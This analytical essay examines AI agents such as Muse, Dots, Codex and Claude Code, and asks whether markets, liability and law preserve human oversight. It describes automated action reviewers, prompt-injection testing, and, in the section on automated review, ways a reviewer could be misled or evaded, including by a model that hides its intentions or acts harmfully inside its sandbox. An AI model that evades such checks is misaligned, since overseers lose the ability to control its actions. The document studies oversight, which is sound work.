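Meta's Muse, one of two agents for everyday tasks that appeared in September 2026, can browse the web, send emails and book travel. Its usage figures seem to show that people delegate eagerly. Meta's chief executive told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in six weeks, and that a quarter of them used it every day (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He said shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200.

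Fewer people used Muse regularly than set it up. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from the first weeks after launch showing that, each week, just over 4 million people used Muse in some way and just over 3 million gave it at least one instruction.

OpenAI's Dots, assistants that can take on continuing responsibilities such as watching for a rise in an internet bill, reached people more slowly. At first they required a personal subscription starting at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited access partly because Dots need so much computing power, and that it added them to its cheaper Plus subscription in December at no extra cost. We can therefore learn little from the early uptake of Dots about how willing people are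 to delegate, because most people had to pay a high price to use them.

Setting up Muse is weak evidence that someone has handed over authority. Muse is free for most people, although heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month (TechRepublic, *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*). It asks for approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and acts alone only on tasks that Meta considers low-risk (Engadget, *Meta reveals its AI agent*). A separate system decides which actions to allow, block or refer to the user (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Dots have similar limits. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its owner bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request "once you approve".

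Someone who buys a $200 coat through Muse keeps the formal right to refuse it but may have given up much of the real authority. Muse made most of the choice if it searched hundreds of coats and showed her one, whereas she made most of it if Muse showed her ten and she studied them all. The sales figures are the same in both cases and don't measure how often people reject what Muse proposes.

Some users have given their agents considerable access. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same call with analysts, mentions that people commonly connect Muse to their email and calendars. It adds that Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, told Meta it had never seen such activity on another service. Linking a bank account takes trust, but users still decide what to buy as long as Muse has to ask them.

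The illustration shows why uptake is such a poor measure of d. Suppose an agent's net gain is 5% of the price, and answering an approval prompt costs the user 1%. If the prompt satisfies her wish to decide, she gains 4% by using the agent with approvals, however large her d is, so all three groups would set it up. If they could switch the prompts off, 46% would do so and the other 54% would keep them. A company that counted only users would not notice that more than half had kept the final decision.

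Early users are probably also more willing than most people to hand over decisions. If 27% of the roughly 300 million adults in the United States and Canada would pay not to choose, as in the lottery experiment, that is about 80 million people, eight times as many as had set up Muse by late October. Muse's first users could all belong to this group, in which case their enthusiasm would be a poor guide to how everyone else will behave.

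Meta could learn more from a simple experiment that lets the agent spend up to $50 without approval for a random group of users and leaves the limit at zero for the rest. If both groups could change the limit, Meta could see how much authority people wanted to hand over by counting how many lowered it to zero or raised it to $50. To estimate d, Meta would also have to offer a discount for accepting the higher limit and guarantee a refund for any purchase the user disliked. Without the refund, people might refuse the discount only because they feared a bad purchase.

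### Delaying adoption or dividing the decisions

How long d delays full delegation depends on how quickly agents improve. Suppose an agent's net gain starts at zero and rises steadily. People who like to decide will then delegate later than people who do not mind either way, by

delay = d ÷ yearly rise in net gain

If d is 14% of the stake, the delay is seven years when the net gain rises by 2 percentage points a year, and about 17 months when it rises by 10. For the £60 dinner, there is no delay because the time saved is already worth more than 14% of the stake. For some large purchases, the gain may never reach 14%, because even a perfect agent can improve only so much on a careful buyer's choice. People who like to decide would then never hand those purchases over.

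The delay applies only to handing over the final decision. As long as agents ask for approval, people can use them for searching, comparing and filling in forms without giving up the choice. So d seems more likely to determine which decisions people keep than to slow the adoption of agents overall. Reluctance to delegate could still slow adoption considerably where people distrust agents, but distrust depends on what they expect from the agent, and a good record can change it.

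People would probably hand over routine purchases and appointments first, and keep expensive purchases, creative work and personal relationships. The surveys fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if everyone's d were zero, because people also trust AI least with emotional matters and have most to lose on expensive purchases. The two explanations imply different behaviour as agents prove reliable. Suppose the traveller's agent has picked fifty hotels and she has liked them all. If she was only guarding against a bad choice, she should by now let it book the next one without asking, but if she values the decision itself, she will still want to confirm the booking.

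## Whether markets reward or punish human oversight

If many travellers still want to confirm the next hotel after liking the last fifty, companies have a reason to sell agents that ask first. Competition might then keep people in charge of AI agents without any law. This argument rests on four premises:

1. Buyers value control features.
2. Sellers earn more by supplying these features than by leaving them out.
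3. The features that buyers value provide effective oversight.
4. The benefits of oversight fall on the buyer.

If any of them is false, the market may fail to provide good oversight. For example, buyers might pay for a confirm button that catches no errors, or refuse to pay for a check that mainly protects strangers.

### What buyers want available and what they use

Buyers value some control features. Many people who would otherwise have refused a forecast accepted it when they could adjust it by two points, and Claude Code users sent back 39% of the agent's plans. But they approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. People also use agents largely to save time, and every approval request uses up some of the time saved.

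A buyer may like knowing that she could make her agent ask before every step, even if she rarely uses that setting. A seller can satisfy her by offering it as an option. But how many actions people actually see depends heavily on the default setting, because many users don't change it. Demand for control may therefore be enough to keep the ask-first setting available without making it the default.

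### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated checks in March as a trial for business customers, and described the ask-first default as "purposefully conservative". On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would make the same change on these plans, although the data it had published to support the change came only from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for the latest version of Claude Code on every plan, though users can still switch to manual approval.

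In auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. The agent then tries to find a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic gave both a safety reason and a commercial one. Users approve prompts out of habit, it argued, so a check that never tires protects them better. An agent that does not stop to ask can also work for hours on a large task. Among business adopters, people who used auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a programmer who keeps the prompts gives up

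1 − 1 ÷ 1.25 = 20%

of the code changes she could have shipped. People who wanted to choose in the lottery experiment gave up 14% of the expected value on average, so many of them would probably let the prompts go at that price. But users selected the mode themselves, and those who did may already have been more productive. If auto mode caused only half the difference, keeping the prompts would cost about 11%, which is less than the 14%. A count of code changes also says little about how much each change is worth.

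In a firm, the person who enjoys deciding seldom pays for the agent. An employer takes into account all the output lost when its programmers stop to approve an agent's steps, but it cares whether they enjoy approving them only if they might otherwise leave or ask for higher pay. Companies that sell agents mainly to employers therefore have less reason to cater to d, the value of deciding for its own sake, than experiments with people's own money would suggest.

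### How rivals set defaults and charge for control

OpenAI had the same problem with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switched off all restrictions or wrote very broad exceptions. A sizeable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command that began with "python". OpenAI responded with Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely.

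Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

OpenAI has nevertheless kept user approval as its starting point. In its guide to permission modes, it advises people to begin most tasks with "Ask for approval", and they must enable Auto-review in the desktop app's settings before they can select it. Zac Hall, an editor at the technology site 9to5Mac, notes that OpenAI at one point withheld automatic approval from its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as an extra precaution. GitHub (2026) made a similar feature generally available for its Copilot agent in October. Users have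 to select the feature, which approves clearly safe requests and refers all others to them.

All three companies therefore sell automated review, but they disagree about whether users should start with it. If programmers cared strongly about approving each step, some should have left Claude Code for its rivals after August. But even a visible shift would be hard to attribute to that preference, because the products also differ in quality and price.

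None of the three appears to charge individuals extra for approving actions themselves. Anthropic has also stopped charging most subscribers for the additional computing that its automated check uses, so it probably expects to earn more from people using the agent for longer than from selling oversight separately.

Sellers seem to earn something from administrator controls, which let an organisation decide what its staff may do with an agent. OpenAI's *Codex manual* lists "essential admin controls" under the Business plan, along with single sign-on, larger virtual machines and no training on the customer's data by default. Because the plan bundles these features, its price does not show what firms would pay for the controls alone.

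These controls also take decisions away from the people who use the agent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes requirements that the company's own staff cannot override, along with records of what agents do. An employee who values deciding for herself may dislike such limits, so employers demand them more out of concern about damage than because of anyone's desire to decide. Employers also don't always use central settings to keep people involved. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

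People may also react badly when someone else oversees them. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants decided how much money to share with another person. Some first saw an AI's prediction of their choice, while for others a previous participant, acting as overseer, decided whether to show it. Participants shared less after seeing the prediction, but they shared least when the overseer had chosen to withhold it. Withholding a prediction is very different from blocking a programmer's command, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who like having control will welcome a human supervisor.

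### Control features and caught mistakes

In Anthropic's test with paid testers, human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because the humans refused six commands that the automated check allowed. With reviewers this inattentive, the approval button offered control but added almost nothing to effective oversight.

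Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users follow that advice, such harm would be more common in manual sessions even if both modes worked equally well.

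If the automated check prevents damage better than prompts do, a programmer who wanted prompts only for that purpose gains from the new default. A programmer who wanted the last word loses it, and a safer agent does not make up for that loss. The premise that valued features provide effective oversight then fails, because people may value prompts that protect them poorly and place no value on more effective checks.

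A buyer can see whether an agent asks for permission, but she cannot easily see how many dangerous actions a hidden check lets through. Sellers can try to solve this by publishing independent tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents by planting malicious instructions in material they would read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. But even without the check, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Almost all of the advantage therefore came from the models, and a buyer would learn little from the comparison about which company's oversight was better.

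Automated review has limits that its makers acknowledge. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, but testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

The seller's interests can also differ from the user's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with personal data, where no contract can cover every future use. Individuals who keep the right to decide about unforeseen uses face endless requests for consent, but an intermediary given that right may put its own interests first. A company that reviews its own agent's actions is in much the same position. If it charges by usage, it earns more when the agent keeps working, although a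 well-publicised accident could cost it far more than the extra usage brings in.

### Harm to other people

The traveller may be booking for four friends as well as herself, using an agent that has copies of all their passports. If it sends the copies to a fraudulent hotel, most of the damage falls on people who did not choose the agent. Let h be the harm that a check prevents on average, s the share of that harm that would fall on the buyer, and c the cost of the check to her. She will use the check if

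s × h + d > c

whereas the check is worth having for everyone together if

h + d > c

Suppose a user can check her AI agent's decisions, and checking prevents £10 of harm on average, £2 of it to her and £8 to her friends. Checking costs her £5 in time and effort, and she values making the final decision herself at £1. She gains £3 from a check that costs £5, so she skips it, although the total benefit is £11. If she had to compensate her friends for any loss, she would check.

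A taste for deciding can protect other people unintentionally. Someone who values the final say at £4 would check the booking even without liability, because £2 + £4 is more than £5. But her friends benefit only if she reads what she approves. If she is satisfied by approving the booking without reading it, she still gets d, but the £8 of harm to them remains.

### Why firms may buy what individuals skip

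Firms often have to pay for damage that their employees cause at work. Suppose a firm has 500 programmers, and each one's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing £200,000 of damage to customers. The firm's expected bill is

500 × 0.001 × £200,000 = £100,000

A monitoring system that prevents half of this damage saves £50,000 a year, so it is worth buying at £40,000. A programmer who does not pay for the damage sees only the interruptions and would switch the system off. An employer therefore has good reason to want controls that its staff cannot override.

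Liability has less effect on individuals than on firms. Someone with £10,000 in savings cannot pay for £200,000 of damage, so the threat of a claim gives her too little reason to prevent it. She would also bear the full cost of setting up monitoring for one agent, while a firm with 500 agents can spread that cost across them.

Even a firm that pays for all the damage has no special reason to prefer human oversight. It does best to buy whatever prevents the most harm for the money. For routine commands, that may be an automated check, and the firm might reserve people for rare and serious decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

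Liability can also encourage firms to collect human approvals without real review. If a court, insurer or client treats approval as proof of care, a firm may ask its staff to approve everything, even when they have no time to read it. A firm has more reason to check whether approvals catch mistakes if it is liable for the damage no matter who approved the work.

### Whether a platform must admit the agent

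A user's agent often works inside an account on someone else's website, and the site's owner may refuse to let it in. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) analyse who should decide whether the agent gets access. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy act in her name, using only the permissions she already has. She can withdraw the proxy's authority at any time.

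Zhang and Xu use two disputes to show the benefits and risks of AI agents. In the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a shopping agent could save customers a lot of searching but also disrupt Amazon's advertising and make fraud harder to detect. The dispute between the messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao raises more serious privacy concerns, because a person's messages also contain information about friends who never agreed to let an agent read them.

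In the model, the user, the agent's maker and the platform first invest in making the agent work well on that platform, then bargain over the gains. Each receives its Shapley value, a standard measure of its share based on how much it adds to every possible group of the parties. If the platform controls access, the user and the maker can gain nothing together without its consent. If the user has a delegation right, the two can still gain something without the platform, say £60. If investments stay the same, the right raises the user's and the maker's shares by a sixth of this, £10 each, and lowers the platform's by £20.

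So far, the right only changes how the money is divided. But the £60 grows with the effort that the user and the agent's maker put in, so they have more reason to make that effort when they know the platform cannot shut them out afterwards.

A delegation right does not solve the problem of harm to others. In the model, the agent's maker receives a third of any reduction in harm. A precaution that prevents £90 of harm therefore earns the maker £30, so the maker will skip it if it costs £40, even though it would leave everyone together £50 better off. Real incentives may be even weaker. Zhang and Xu subtract all the harm from the gains that the three parties divide, but a friend whose messages leak takes no part in the bargaining, and the three parties may ignore her loss.

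Zhang and Xu propose a certification system under which a platform would have to admit any agent that meets standards for authorisation, security, record-keeping and limited use of data, but could exclude any other agent. Oversight would then earn money for the agent's maker by giving it access to customers, even if those customers would never pay for oversight separately. Zhang and Xu's simulations suggest that this can work better than giving full control to either side, but they describe the simulations as illustrations and do not estimate the effects of any real dispute.

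Certification could still reward the wrong features. An examiner can easily confirm that an agent has a button for withdrawing permission, but it is much harder to test whether the agent's checks stop harmful actions. The platform also benefits from strict standards if they keep out agents that compete with its own services.

### Rules that require a person

Some laws require human oversight whether or not buyers want it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It would not cover most agents that book trips or write code. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two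 qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the bodies writing the technical standards missed their deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published only one standard, on quality management.

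A rule that applies to all sellers can protect a careful one from losing customers to a rival that skips human oversight, because both must pay for it. But Article 14 requires oversight by people, so an automated check alone could not satisfy it, however many errors it caught. A firm might then add an inattentive human reviewer who contributes as little as the testers in Anthropic's study.

The EU AI Act partly addresses this danger by requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. A recruiter who has 20 seconds for each application may know about automation bias and still have no time to question the AI's ranking. In *EU AI Act shines light on human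 oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

A rule could instead require close human review at first and relax it as evidence builds up. For example, a regulator could let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, provided a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician would review the AI's decisions after they were made, and from then on would check only a weekly sample.

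This schedule concentrates the physician's attention on the period when least is known about the AI. Suppose it makes a serious mistake with 1% of patients and the physician recognises every one. The chance of finding no mistakes is

first 100 patients: 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

first 500 patients: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.7%

A clean record after 100 patients would be only modest evidence of safety, which is a reason for the physician to keep reviewing every decision for the next 400. Even after that, if mistakes affected one patient in 1,000, the physician would have a 61% chance of having found none among the first 500. The weekly sample helps detect such rare errors and any later decline in quality.

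Under this kind of rule, a company must pay for close human oversight at first but can expect the cost to fall as it treats more patients. The rule keeps human oversight in place for a time without making the product permanently more expensive than a less careful rival's.

### When oversight pays

Sellers are most likely to profit from human approval when an agent asks for it rarely, and only on important decisions that the buyer can judge and where she would bear the harm of a mistake. Confirming a non-refundable hotel booking takes a traveller ten seconds, which costs her about 4p if her time is worth £15 an hour. A seller that removed this step would save her little and could lose her as a customer after one wrong booking. If she also enjoys making the final decision, the seller has another reason to keep asking.

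Competition discourages human approval when an agent asks hundreds of times about small steps that are hard to understand, because buyers then prefer the faster product. Employers have even less reason than individuals to pay for the pleasure of deciding. Automated checks may protect people better, but sellers have a strong reason to improve them only if buyers can compare the checks' results or somebody has to pay for the damage. If the harm falls on strangers and nobody is liable, a seller can drop human approval without replacing it with anything effective.

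Firms can profit from the appearance of control when buyers see the approval button but not the errors reviewers miss. They can also use it to cheaply satisfy a contract or regulation that requires only a person's approval. Employers and regulators could detect ineffective review by occasionally planting a harmless fake error and counting how many reviewers notice it. If a firm's reviewers catch one planted error in seven, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the firm would have good reason to give them fewer decisions and more time, or to stop counting their approvals as a safeguard.
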